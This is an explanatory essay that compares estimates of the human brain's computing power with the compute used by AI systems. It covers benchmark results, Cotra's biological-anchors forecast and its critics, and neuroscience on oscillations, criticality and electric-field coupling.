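The model's width is how many numbers it uses to represent each token. In each layer, comparing the new token with an earlier one takes two FLOPs per number, and bringing in the earlier token's information takes another two per number.

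In a hypothetical model with 60 layers and a width of 8,000, attention over 1,000 tokens of context adds 1.9e9 FLOPs per token, about 2% of what Mistral Large 4 uses on its parameters. At 100,000 tokens of context, attention adds 1.9e11 FLOPs, twice what Mistral Large 4 uses on its parameters. At a million tokens it adds 20 times that parameter computation, and the total at 50 tokens per second rises to about 1e14 FLOP/s. Many real models use less because developers have found ways to reduce the computation attention needs.

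Repeated attempts can add far more computation. PutnamBench is a set of 672 problems from the Putnam, a mathematics contest for undergraduates in North America. Systems must write their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) lists the results as of January 2026. Hilbert solved 462 problems, making an average of 1,840 attempts per problem. Aleph Prover solved 668, at an average cost of $68. Seed-Prover 1.5, from ByteDance, solved 581, using the equivalent of ten days on an Nvidia H20 chip for each problem.

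An H20 performs about 1.5e14 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, so it would perform 1.3e20 FLOPs in ten days at full speed. Putnam contestants have six hours for 12 problems, or half an hour per problem. At 1e15 FLOP/s, a brain would perform 1.8e18 FLOPs in that half hour. By this measure, Seed-Prover could use about 70 times as much computation on a problem as a human contestant.

A model's speed in FLOP/s is only part of the comparison with a brain. To find out whether a machine needs less computing power than a brain for a task, we have to add up the computation used in all its attempts and divide by the time a person would take.

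### Three tasks from 2020

Carlsmith gave three examples of what he meant by human task performance: solving a complex software problem within an hour, reviewing a paper submitted to *Nature*, and getting a perfect score on a new Putnam contest within six hours.

AI systems have essentially done the last of these. In the 2025 Putnam, the best human score was 110 out of 120 and the median was 2. *LEAP* (Kung, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that proved all 12 problems in Lean. It uses Gemini 3.1 Pro, a general-purpose model from Google, inside a program that splits each theorem into smaller claims and saves each proven claim for reuse. If a proof fails, the model gets Lean's error messages and tries again. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that two other systems, AxiomProver and Numina-Lean-Agent, also solved all 12.

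LEAP took 122 minutes on its slowest problem, so it could finish within six hours by working on all 12 at once. Axiom's system took up to 518 minutes on a problem and Numina's up to 2,040, so neither could have finished in that time. LEAP had advantages over a contestant, because it received the problems already translated into Lean and could make two full runs at each.

Kung and colleagues report that LEAP used about 28 million tokens in total. Google hasn't published the size of Gemini 3.1 Pro. If it had as many active parameters as Mistral Large 4, the 12 proofs would have taken 2.7e18 FLOPs, not counting attention. Spread over six hours, that is 1.3e14 FLOP/s, about 25 times the computing power needed to generate one stream of text at 50 tokens per second. If the model were ten times larger, the figure would be 1.3e15 FLOP/s. This rough calculation puts the computing power needed for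 a perfect Putnam score near Carlsmith's central estimate, well above the 5e12 FLOP/s from the simple rule.

Much of that computation probably went into writing valid Lean, which human contestants don't have to do. Without the surrounding program, Gemini solved none of the problems in 128 attempts at each. Kung and colleagues conclude from tests on a different set of problems that writing valid Lean is harder for the model than the mathematics. Models have also done well when writing proofs in ordinary prose. In July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad under contest time limits, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026). Former medallists gave its proofs 35 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal. Google DeepMind's model got the same score, with official certification.

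The best evidence on software comes from METR, a research group that tests AI systems. It measures a model's time horizon, which is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) put the horizon at 214 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. METR later found that a flaw in its method had inflated recent values by up to 20%. Even so, both models should succeed on most tasks that take a programmer an hour.

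A model with a time horizon of five hours fails half the tasks of that length, and METR mostly uses tasks with clear goals that a program can score, so the result doesn't show that the model can replace a programmer for five hours. The measure is also no longer reliable for the strongest models. In May 2026 METR estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of 16 hours or more, and said that its current tasks can't reliably measure longer horizons.

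It is harder to say whether AI can review a *Nature* paper, because a review has no answer key and human reviewers vary a lot. Carlsmith noted in 2020 that, depending on your opinion of peer review, it was debatable whether GPT-3 could already do it, and today's models are far stronger. They can certainly write a plausible review within a week, but a useful reviewer also has to notice when an important result is wrong, and few tests measure that.

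### How close AI is to human performance

Those three tasks are a small sample. The strongest evidence that AI has caught up with people comes from mathematics and from puzzles designed to be unfamiliar. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems from Epoch AI, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). In July 2025 the best score on an earlier version of the set was about 5%.

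ARC-AGI-3 tests something closer to learning on the spot. It consists of small games without instructions, so players have to discover the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them, while the best AI score in March 2026 was about 0.5%. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), from the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard supporting software and 99.9% with features that OpenAI had designed to manage the model's context. The foundation treats the lower figure as the fair comparison with other models, and it doesn't claim that Astra has reached human-level intelligence. The gap between the scores suggests that much of the model's shortfall with the standard software came from failing to keep track of what had happened in the game.

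Open research problems have been harder. *LeanMarathon* (2026) reports that AlphaProof Nexus, a system that searches for proofs in Lean, solved 9 of the 353 problems it tried from a list left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and 44 of 492 conjectures about number sequences. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* describes the Erdős problems that AI solved in January 2026 as relatively easy. One of them was a question from a 2012 test for choosing China's olympiad team. But these results predate GPT-6 Astra, and mathematicians couldn't solve most of the problems either.

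*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) is a better test of ordinary research. It gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to a leading AI conference, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The papers' original authors graded the results. The agents did all of the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on either question. Two papers are a small sample, and stronger models have come out since the study appeared in July.

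A lack of computing power probably doesn't explain this failure. If an H100 rents for about $2 an hour, $1,000 buys 1.8e21 FLOPs at full speed. That is more than three times as many as a brain running at 1e15 FLOP/s would perform in six days. The comparison is loose because the agents needed some of the money for experiments. But nothing in the study suggests that a faster computer would have helped them find better ideas.

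### From these tasks to the whole of the brain's work

If a machine can do a person's work on 1e13 FLOP/s, the brain should not need more than that to do the same work. One problem with applying this argument is that the machine whose size is known may not be the one that got the good results. We know how much computation Mistral Large 4 uses per token, but the scores on ARC-AGI-3 and FrontierMath belong to GPT-6 Astra, whose size is secret. The Putnam results also took millions of tokens. A range of about 1e13 to 1e15 FLOP/s is plausible for contest mathematics and hour-long programming tasks, but nobody outside the companies can confirm it.

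Even a confirmed figure would apply only to the tasks the machine can do. A computer can multiply two 32-bit numbers in one FLOP, while a person doing it mentally uses a great many spikes, but that one FLOP is not an estimate of what the brain's work as a whole requires. The brain evolved for seeing and moving, and it may be as inefficient at algebra and programming as it is at multiplication. If so, the computation used by a machine that matched people at most office work would be weak evidence of how much the rest of the brain's work requires.

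That may not matter much if human-level AI means AI that can do intellectual work, because such work doesn't seem to need the whole brain. The cerebellum, which is important for coordinating movement, contains about 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons. Carlsmith cites reports of people born without a cerebellum whose intelligence is only mildly affected, though others are severely impaired and some researchers dispute the mildest cases. He also cites a study of patients who had surgery on one whole hemisphere to treat severe epilepsy. IQ changed by less than 15 points in 34 of the 53 patients with IQ scores, although in many of them the diseased half may have been doing little before the operation.

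Carlsmith is nevertheless reluctant to cut his estimate by 80% to exclude the cerebellum. He wants the estimate to cover everything people do, including neurosurgery and calligraphy, which probably depend on the cerebellum. Excluding it would also lower the estimate by less than its share of the brain's neurons, because it accounts for only about 10% of the brain's mass and less than 10% of its energy use.

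Perception might add only moderately to the total. Running the object detector EfficientDet-D7 on ten images per second takes 3e12 FLOP/s, and adding that to the computation used by Mistral Large 4 gives about 8e12 FLOP/s. But locating objects in still pictures is a small part of vision, because people also judge distances, predict how things will move and see what they could do with them. A program that did all this as well as a person might need much more computation.

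A system that proves theorems can spend two hours on a hard step, so a slow computer is enough if the user can wait, but a robot that trips has only a fraction of a second to compute how to recover. No robot yet matches people across the ordinary range of physical work, so there is no machine to measure with the functional method. Moravec's figure for the retina shows how easily an estimate can be wrong when it is based on a machine that does only the best-understood part of the job.

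People also learn while they work. A language model's parameters normally stay fixed after training, so it retains what it learns on a job only while that information is in its context or in notes it can reread. A developer could keep training the model as it works. This would add a backward pass for each token, which takes about twice as much computation as producing the token. At 50 tokens per second, Mistral Large 4 would then need about 1.5e13 FLOP/s, far below 1e15 FLOP/s. However, current methods need far more examples than a person does to learn the same thing.

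## The computation needed to learn, and forecasts built on it

A graphics processor performs as many FLOPs per second running a language model with random parameters as running a trained one, but the model with random parameters writes gibberish. Hardware fast enough to run a human-level mind therefore isn't enough to produce one, because somebody still has to find the right parameters by training.

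For a language model, the training total is easy to estimate. With the backward pass included, each token takes about 6 FLOPs per active parameter instead of 2:

*Training FLOPs ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens*

OpenAI trained GPT-3, a 2020 model with 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. The training used 3.2e23 FLOPs. A machine running at 1e15 FLOP/s, Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain, would take about ten years to do that much computation.

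### Forecasts from hardware alone

The best-known early forecasts were about when computers would be as fast as the brain, and much less about training. Hans Moravec justified this focus in *When will computer hardware match the human brain* (1998), where he argued that AI programs tend to improve at the same pace as the computers available to researchers.

In the 1970s Hans Moravec estimated the brain's speed at 1e12 operations per second by counting its switching operations. According to his retrospective *Robot Predictions Evolution*, others thought this horribly pessimistic, because the computers that AI researchers used ran at only 1e6. By 1998 his work on the retina had raised the figure to 1e14, and he predicted that cheap machines would reach it in the 2020s.

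Moravec's hardware forecast more or less came true. In 2020, the $10,000 V100 ran at about the speed he had estimated for the human brain. The H100 is ten times faster and costs about $40,000, which lowered the price of that speed to about $4,000. In *Rise of the Robots*, Moravec expected intelligence to come later than the hardware, with robots that had computers of this speed starting to rival human intelligence by 2050.

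Ray Kurzweil predicted in 1999 that by about 2020 a $1,000 computer would match the brain, at 2e16 calculations per second. At the V100's price, $1,000 bought about 1e13 FLOP/s in 2020, 2,000 times less than he predicted. He also predicted machines as intelligent as people by 2029, which many forecasters now consider plausible. His error about the $1,000 computer hardly affects whether that date is right, because companies train AI on many thousands of chips at once.

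### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) is the most detailed attempt to include training. It estimates when someone could afford to train "transformative AI" (TAI), meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra first estimated how much computation the training would take with the methods of 2020, and then when that much would become affordable.

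She offered six answers to the question of how much, each tied to a biological quantity that she called an anchor. The simplest is the computation a brain performs while a person grows up. Cotra allowed 1e9 seconds, or about 32 years, for a newborn to reach peak productivity:

*1e15 FLOP/s × 1e9 seconds = 1e24 FLOPs*

Cotra didn't think the simple figure would be enough. AI systems already needed far more experience than a person gets in a lifetime, and babies may be born with useful expectations about faces, language and physical objects. Paul Christiano had also compared human inventions with their natural counterparts, and found that the inventions typically cost 1,000 to 100,000 times more to make. Cotra settled, "somewhat arbitrarily", on 1,000 times the simple figure, or 1e27 FLOPs. She then ruled out amounts so small that a company could already have paid for them and succeeded, which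 raised her median to 1e28.

Three of the other anchors use the brain's computing speed to set the size of an artificial network. Cotra assumed that the network would need 1e16 FLOP/s, ten times her figure for the brain, because AI designs were still crude. She gave it about 3e14 parameters because the number of parameters in existing networks rises roughly in proportion to their computation. She then used trends from smaller networks to estimate that it would need roughly 1e13 training examples.

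The length of each example, which Cotra called the effective horizon, matters a great deal. It is roughly how long a model must act before its trainer can tell whether a change to its parameters helped. The trainer can tell at once if the model is predicting the next word, but might need a year if it is learning to run a research project.

*Training FLOPs = FLOPs per second of experience × seconds per example × number of examples*

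This gives 1e16 × 1 × 1e13 = 1e29 FLOPs with one-second examples and about 3e36 with year-long ones. Cotra's medians are somewhat higher, evidently because she combined wide ranges of values instead of single numbers. She called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty and split it into three bands.

The genome anchor keeps the running speed of 1e16 FLOP/s but assumes only as many parameters as there are bytes in the human genome, about 7.5e8. The rationale is that evolution searched among compact genomes rather than all possible brains, and engineers might do the same. Cotra doubted this, partly because mice have genomes of about the same size. She also calculated that if genome size determined the cost of training, about $2 million would be enough to train a small model that learns new video games as quickly as a person, but people had tried to build such a model without success.

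The evolution anchor is the total computation done by all nervous systems since neurons first appeared, about 1e16 seconds ago. Cotra assumed that the average ancestor was like a nematode worm, with a nervous system doing 1e4 FLOP/s, and that 1e21 of them were alive at any time. That gives 1e25 FLOP/s, or 1e41 FLOPs over the whole period. This total leaves out the computation needed to simulate the animals' environment, which could be large.

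| Anchor | Median training FLOPs | Cotra's weight |
|---|---|---|
| A human lifetime | 1e28 | 5% |
| Network, examples of 1 second to 17 minutes | 1e31 | 20% |
| The genome | 3e33 | 10% |
| Network, examples of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3e34 | 30% |
| Network, examples of 12 days to 32 years | 1e38 | 15% |
| Evolution | 1e41 | 10% |

She kept the last 10% for the possibility that none of these would be enough.

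Cotra converted her estimates of the FLOPs needed into dates by assuming that the price of computation would halve about every 2.5 years, and that better algorithms would halve the amount of computation needed every two to three years. She expected spending on the largest training run to reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, up to 1% of the largest economy's output. The median date was 2052, which she rounded to 2050.

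In 2022 she moved her median to about 2040. She had come to think that AI able to automate most AI research would count as transformative, because it would speed up all later advances. Such a system could do its work without learning new skills as efficiently as a person does, so training on short examples might be enough.

### Training runs overtake a human lifetime

Companies rarely publish how much computation they use, so most of the figures below are outside estimates. The estimate for Gemini Ultra comes from Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation. Meta, however, published the number of parameters (405 billion) and training tokens (15.6 trillion) for its largest Llama 3.1 model, so the rule above gives the total computation used to train it.

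| System | Training FLOPs | Multiple of the simple lifetime figure |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaStar, which plays a video game, 2019 | 1e23 | 0.1 |
| GPT-3, 2020 | 3e23 | 0.3 |
| GPT-4, 2023 | 2e25 | 20 |
| Gemini Ultra, 2023 | 5e25 | 50 |
| Llama 3.1, 2024 | 3.8e25 | 38 |
| Grok 4, 2025 | 5e26 | 500 |

Training GPT-4 took about 20 times as much computation as the simple sum gives for a person's first 32 years. GPT-4 could recall more facts than anyone alive, but it couldn't do most people's jobs. So with the methods of 2023, one lifetime's worth of computation wasn't enough to produce human-level AI.

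Perhaps the brain computes faster than 1e15 FLOP/s. A lifetime of computation would equal GPT-4's training if the brain ran at 2e16 FLOP/s, which is within Carlsmith's range of 1e13 to 1e17. Equaling Grok 4's training would require 5e17 FLOP/s, which is above that range. A faster brain could therefore explain the comparisons with older models, but less easily those with newer ones.

The comparison also understates a little what the models learned. GPT-4 learned law, chemistry, programming and dozens of languages, and no person learns all of that in 32 years. Some of the extra computation went into this breadth, but breadth doesn't explain why a model trained on thousands of textbooks on a subject still makes mistakes that a good student would not.

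### How little experience people need

People seem to learn much more from each example than AI models do. Cotra calculated that a person would need about 100 billion seconds to read the 300 billion tokens GPT-3 was trained on, or 100 lifetimes of 32 years each, without sleep. At that rate, reading Llama 3.1's training text would take about 5,000 lifetimes. She estimated that AlphaStar had 10,000 lifetimes of experience and that OpenAI Five, which plays the video game *Dota 2*, had 200.

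Children learn language from far fewer words than a person could read in a lifetime. A common rough estimate puts the number of words a child hears by age 13 at 100 million at most. At three quarters of a word per token, GPT-3's training text was more than 2,000 times as long, and Llama 3.1's more than 100,000 times as long.

Children also see, touch and move, so a word count leaves out most of what reaches their brains. At 1.6 billion bits per second, one eye's colour-sensitive cells can transmit about 5e16 bytes over 13 years of waking hours, hundreds of times the size of Llama 3.1's training text. But most of those bytes repeat what the eye transmitted a moment earlier, and people who are blind from birth still learn to talk and reason, so vision can't account for most of the gap.

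Evolution may account for some of the difference. A baby's brain starts with wiring and learning rules that evolved over hundreds of millions of years, while a network starts from random numbers. If we count evolution's work as part of a person's training, the human total could be anywhere up to 1e41 FLOPs, and GPT-4's training used very little computation by comparison.

However, humans can't have inherited many trained parameters from evolution, because a 750-megabyte genome can't specify the strengths of 1e14 synapses one by one. It can hold a plan for growing a brain and rules by which the brain learns. Such a plan may have taken a great deal of computation to find but take little to use. If so, the computation needed for human-level AI depends largely on whether researchers can find an equally good plan without repeating evolution's search.

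### How fast algorithms improve

Better algorithms let developers reach the same result with less computation. Researchers measure this by choosing a fixed target, such as a certain accuracy at labelling pictures, and working out how much computation each year's best method needs in training to reach it.

To estimate how quickly the required computation falls, Cotra relied mainly on a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who retrained image classifiers released from 2012 to 2019. Over that period, the computation needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, the leading classifier of 2012, fell by a factor of 44, halving every 16 months. Cotra assumed a slower rate in her forecast because researchers can tune their methods directly to a narrow test like this one, but not to a transformative system that doesn't exist yet.

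Later estimates for the most advanced systems give much faster rates. The last column below shows how much the computation needed would fall over a decade at each rate.

| Estimate | Time to halve the computation | Reduction over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's forecast, 2020 | about 2.5 years | 16 times |
| Hernandez and Brown, image classifiers | 16 months | 180 times |
| Language models and computer vision, cited in *GATE* | 9 months | 10,000 times |
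| Epoch AI's later figure | 7.6 months | 59,000 times |

According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors*, a 2026 retrospective on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, the measured rate of progress varies by a factor of ten depending on the difficulty of the target. Researchers had already found most of the easy savings on AlexNet's task, so progress there looked slow. A single rate is also a simplification, because a new method may save a lot of computation in a large training run and little in a small one.

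This assumption caused most of the error in Cotra's forecast. In 2025 John Crox checked a later version of her model against Epoch AI's data and found that she had been close on spending and on the price of computation. But "effective compute", physical computation multiplied by the gains from better algorithms, had grown by a factor of 10.7 per year, compared with the 3.6 she expected. Most of the difference came from algorithms, which had improved by a factor of 3 per year instead of 1.3.

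Grok 4 was trained with 5e26 FLOPs, five years after Cotra's report. If algorithms improved threefold each year, that was equivalent to using 243 times as much computation with 2020 algorithms, or about 1.2e29 FLOPs. This is more than the lifetime anchor requires and about one-eightieth of what the anchor with the shortest examples requires. If this 2020-equivalent computation grew 10.7 times per year, training runs would reach the shortest-examples anchor in 2027 and the middle one, at 3e34 FLOPs, in late 2030. With Cotra's slower rate for algorithms, Grok 4's training would be equivalent to only about 2e27 FLOPs.

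If the same growth rates continue, revising the estimate of the brain's speed tenfold would move the forecast by only a few years. Cotra noted that training a model ten times larger than hers would take about 100 times as much computation, because a larger network also needs more examples. Growth of 3.6 times per year makes up a factor of 100 in 3.6 years, and growth of 10.7 times per year does so in less than two. Continued growth depends on money, electricity and chip factories.

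### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky attacked the whole approach in 2021. His main objection was that evolved and engineered systems do the same job in different ways, so we can't learn anything useful about one from the resources the other uses. He parodied the approach by arguing that, since the brain runs on 20 watts, human-level AI should have arrived as soon as engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts.

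He also expected researchers to discover new methods that would make Cotra's calculations irrelevant. When pressed to use a biological comparison, he said that Moravec had wrongly ignored training, and that the computation needed for training lay somewhere between that of evolution and that of a human childhood (*Bio Anchors*, a summary of the dispute). By Cotra's estimates, that range is 1e24 to 1e41 FLOPs. He thought better methods would move AI away from evolution's blind search and towards the way a child learns.

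One reply is that the anchors were never meant to find the most efficient method. Epoch AI's 2022 guide to the report points out that training one giant model is an unusually brute-force way to build AI, so the date when it becomes affordable could serve as a "soft upper bound". This is reasonable, because if a known method would work at some price, better methods can only bring the date forward. But the argument supports the late end of Cotra's forecast, not her median, which is the number people quoted.

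Christiano's comparisons between technology and nature are another reply. If human inventions usually do worse than their natural counterparts by a few orders of magnitude, then biology gives some evidence about engineering, although the size of the gap varies widely. The parody about watts works because power supply never held AI back. Progress since 2020 has shown that a lack of computation largely did.

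Astral Codex Ten found that no new method had overturned the trend by 2026, and that AI had improved largely through more computation, as Cotra assumed. Yudkowsky had argued that AI would arrive before 2050 even if existing methods were too slow, because people would find better ones. His conclusion about timing also looks right so far, although the better methods haven't appeared.

Astral Codex Ten also reports that removing every anchor except the one for a brain-sized network with training examples lasting hours to days barely changes the result, because the extreme anchors roughly cancel out. It is hard to tell whether this was good design or luck. The blogger Nostalgebraist criticized the model more pointedly, arguing that its result depended on one or two assumptions about growth, despite its many parts. He mainly meant the assumption that hardware would keep improving, but he also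 noted that little research supported the figure for algorithms.

### Byrnes's case for much less computation

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, thinks human-level AI could need far less computation than today's systems use. In 2023 he estimated a 75% chance that a high-end gaming computer of the time could run human-level AI at human speed, once researchers knew the right algorithm and had spent a few years making it efficient. Such a computer performs around 1e14 FLOP/s.

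He argues that the brain's abilities come mostly from a learning algorithm that works within one lifetime, and that much of a neuron's complexity is only biology's way of carrying it out. A chip could carry out the same algorithm more directly. Learning would then take about as much experience as one person gets.

If so, training would take 1e23 FLOPs (1e14 FLOP/s for 1e9 seconds), less than a third of what GPT-3 took. A developer renting H100s at $2 an hour each and running them at full speed would pay about $56,000.

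Cotra's strong argument against estimates this low was that some company would already have paid so little for something so valuable. The argument has less force against Byrnes, because a company can't buy an algorithm that nobody has found. But relying on an undiscovered algorithm also makes his estimate hard to test. Children show that some process can learn this efficiently, but nobody has shown that the process is simple enough to write down or that it runs well on a graphics processor. We also can't use hardware trends to predict when someone will find the algorithm. If Byrnes is right, the hardware has been sufficient for years, and human-level AI could follow soon after the discovery, which might happen next year or in thirty years.

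### What forecasters use now

In 2023 Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, extended Cotra's model to include AI that speeds up AI research, which moved the median forecast from 2053 to 2043. When Crox put Epoch AI's measured growth rates into Davidson's version, the forecast became 2030.

Most newer forecasts start from what AI systems can do instead of from the brain. The usual measure is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) assumes that this length doubles every 170 days and estimates that models will complete month-long tasks 80% of the time in about four years. Four years contain 8.6 doublings, a 390-fold increase, which implies a starting length of about 25 minutes. If the length doubled every three months, reaching month-long tasks would take about two years.

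The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used time horizons in its original model to estimate how much effective compute an "Automated Coder" would need. It defines this as AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. The model uses time horizons to estimate how far AI still has to advance, whereas Cotra used the brain.

Researchers can check a time horizon against new models every few months, which they can't do for an estimate of how many FLOPs evolution performed. However, forecasters still have to decide what length of task amounts to human-level ability, even though METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs.

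Brain figures survive mainly in economic models, which need a number for the computation that would automate everything. *GATE* uses three of them:

- **Training.** Epoch AI took its central estimate for automating every task, about 3e36 FLOPs, from Cotra, along with a range from 1e33 to 1e41.
- **Running.** For the hardest tasks, it started from Carlsmith's 1e15 FLOP/s and raised it to about 3e16, on the ground that the brain is very efficient.
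- **Room for better algorithms.** A person's first 30 years take about 1e24 FLOPs, a trillion times less than Davidson's estimate for training human-level AI. Epoch AI treats this as one rough sign of how far algorithms might improve, alongside two others. Its default limit is far lower, at 10,000 to 100,000 times.

The training figure looks too high for the way *GATE* uses it. Cotra estimated it for the algorithms of 2020, but *GATE* measures effective compute relative to the algorithms of early 2025. If algorithms improved threefold each year, the same requirement would be about 140 times smaller in 2025 terms. The range is wide enough to cover the difference, but at the recent growth rate this correction alone would bring full automation forward by about two years.

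## Collective properties of neural tissue and of artificial networks

The estimates so far mostly treat the brain as separate cells that send each other signals. Some scientists think that what the tissue does as a whole also matters. They have proposed that thinking depends on rhythms, on a balance between silence and runaway activity, on electric fields, or on quantum effects.

A hardware estimate depends on whether a computer model could reproduce a collective property of neural tissue and how much computation that would add. Even a property that is vital to thinking adds nothing to the estimate if it appears in any good model of the neurons without being added separately.

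### Synchronised oscillations

When many neurons fire in rhythm, their combined currents make voltage waves that electrodes can detect through the skull. The waves range from about one cycle per second in deep sleep to roughly 30 to 100 in the "gamma" rhythm. In 2005 the neuroscientist Pascal Fries proposed that these rhythms control which parts of the brain can influence each other. A neuron in a rhythmic group is easier to excite at some moments of the cycle than at others, so incoming spikes have more effect when the sender's rhythm is synchronized with the receiver's.

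A rhythm that accompanies thinking could be just a by-product, so the best evidence that it matters comes from disturbing it. In 2020 Kathleen Cho and colleagues disturbed one such rhythm in mice that had learned which cues led to a reward. When the rule changed, inhibitory cells on the two sides of the prefrontal cortex became more synchronised, at about 40 cycles per second. The researchers then used flashes of light to drive these cells at that frequency. If the two sides received their flashes out of step, the mice stuck to the old rule. Flashes in step didn't have this effect, and neither did out-of-step flashes at other frequencies, so the effect came from the timing of the flashes rather than from stimulation alone. But the mice needed the synchrony only when the new rule used familiar cues that hadn't mattered before. They could learn about new cues, or reverse an old rule, without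 it.

Computer models produce such rhythms easily. Excitatory cells activate inhibitory cells, which silence the whole group for several milliseconds. When the inhibition fades, the excitatory cells fire together again. Networks of a thousand point neurons do this without being programmed to oscillate.

Simulating the rhythm therefore takes no extra FLOPs, but it limits how long the time-steps can be. A 40-hertz cycle lasts 25 milliseconds, so the 10-millisecond steps in the lowest estimate for firing decisions are too long to capture it. Izhikevich's model uses 1-millisecond steps, which are short enough, and its 1.3e15 FLOP/s already includes the computation for the rhythm.

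### Activity near a critical point

Suppose each spike in a network causes, on average, σ further spikes. If σ is below 1, a burst of activity dies out, and if it is above 1, the burst grows until something stops it. A network with σ at exactly 1 is at a critical point. Below that point, the total number of spikes that follow from one, counting the first, is:

*1 + σ + σ² + … = 1 / (1 − σ)*

This gives 10 spikes when σ is 0.9 and 50 when it is 0.98. Near the critical point, a small signal can travel far without activating the whole network, which might help the brain respond to both faint and strong inputs.

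In 2003 John Beggs and Dietmar Plenz recorded bursts of activity in slices of rat cortex with arrays of 60 electrodes. The number of bursts of a given size was proportional to that size to the power −1.5, so a burst ten times larger was about 32 times rarer. Theory predicts this pattern at a critical point, but other processes can produce similar patterns. Jens Wilting and Viola Priesemann later used recordings from living rats, cats and monkeys to estimate σ directly, and got about 0.98, slightly below the critical point.

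In 2009 Woodrow Shew and colleagues disturbed the balance between excitation and inhibition in cultured rat cortex, using drugs that weakened one or the other. The cultures distinguished the widest range of stimulus strengths when their activity looked critical, and either kind of drug narrowed the range. An effect on behaviour is much harder to show, because a drug that shifts an animal's brain away from the critical point also changes many other things.

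A programmer can move a simulated network towards or away from the critical point by scaling the strengths of its connections, which adds no computation. Designers of artificial networks already do something similar when they choose starting parameters that keep signals from fading or growing out of control as they pass through the layers. Deep networks are hard to train otherwise.

### Electric fields between neurons

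The currents in a neuron also create an electric field in the fluid around it, and the field slightly changes the voltage across the membranes of neighbouring cells. Neuroscientists call this effect, which needs no synapse, ephaptic coupling. *Neural Synchronization Through Electric Field Effects* (Shifman and Lewis, 2017) describes the usual assumption that it plays a negligible role outside a few circuits, because a field is diffuse and can't act selectively on particular cells.

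One exception is in the cerebellum, where certain inhibitory cells wrap their axons around the start of a Purkinje cell's axon but form hardly any synapses there. According to the review *Increased understanding of complex neuronal circuits in the cerebellar cortex*, the electric field from these wrapped axons can briefly inhibit the Purkinje cell, faster than a synapse could.

In *Ephaptic coupling of cortical neurons*, Anastassiou, Perin and colleagues (2011) tested whether electric fields matter in the cortex. They placed up to 12 electrodes in and around single pyramidal cells in slices of rat brain. They blocked the synapses with drugs, so that only the field could affect the cell, and applied weak oscillating fields like those in a living brain. The fields changed the cell's voltage by less than 0.5 millivolts. A resting neuron needs a rise of about 15 millivolts to fire, so these fields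 can't trigger a spike by themselves.

These fields can shift the timing of spikes that would have happened anyway. When the researchers also injected enough current to make 25 cells fire a few times per second, the field left the number of spikes unchanged but made them tend to occur at a particular point in its cycle. Slow fields worked best, with 0.74 millivolts per millimetre enough for a detectable effect at one cycle per second. At 30 cycles per second, it took 5.6 millivolts per millimetre, slightly more than the brain's own fields usually reach.

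This entrainment appears modest, although Anastassiou and colleagues call it strong. On a scale from 0, where spike timing is unrelated to the field, to 1, where all spikes occur at the same point in the field's cycle, they measured 0.145 for the strongest slow field.

A weak influence on each cell can have a larger effect on a network when all its cells receive it at once. Rebollo, Telenczuk and colleagues (2021), in *Modulation of intercolumnar synchronization by endogenous electric fields in cerebral cortex*, cut slices of visual cortex in two and left the halves touching. Each half produced its own slow waves, like those of deep sleep. They changed the rhythm of one half with tiny puffs of glutamate, a neurotransmitter. In one slice, they raised it from 0.28 to 0.66 cycles per second, and the other half sped up from 0.43 to 0.77. When they slowed the first half to 0.33, the other slowed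 to 0.23.

This worked in 10 of 16 slices, and the second half took about 17 seconds to adjust. Electrical signals still crossed when the researchers put a Teflon barrier in the cut, which rules out leaking chemicals. When they turned one half upside down, so that its layers no longer lined up with those of the other half, the influence on rhythm disappeared, as expected if the field acts along the length of parallel cells. But they tried the inversion in only three slices. Slow waves are also a favourable case, because nearly all the neurons in the tissue take part.

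### Do fields direct the neurons?

Dimitris Pinotsis of City St George's, University of London, and Earl Miller of MIT make the much bolder claim that electric fields organise the neurons that hold a memory. For their paper *In vivo ephaptic coupling allows memory network formation* (2023), they reanalysed recordings from two monkeys doing a memory task. A dot appeared in one of six positions, and the monkeys had to remember the position for three quarters of a second and then look towards it. Each monkey had 32 electrodes in each of two brain areas that help control eye movements.

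Pinotsis and Miller first compared two models of the recordings, one with ephaptic coupling and one without. The ephaptic model fitted better for four of the six positions in one area and for two in the other. They attribute its failures to overfitting.

Their main evidence comes from Granger causality, a statistical test of whether knowing one quantity improves predictions of another. The test usually uses past values to predict future ones. Because fields act almost instantly, they applied it across space instead, and asked whether the field at some locations helped predict neural activity at the next location. For one position, the score was 7.83 from field to activity and 0.04 from activity to field. They concluded that the field drives the neurons.

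This conclusion is doubtful because they calculated the field from modelled neural activity instead of measuring it independently. The field at any point is a blend of the activity around it, including activity at the next location, so it could help predict that activity even if it had no effect on any neuron. The same blending would make the field look steadier than the activity, which they also take as a sign that the field controls the activity.

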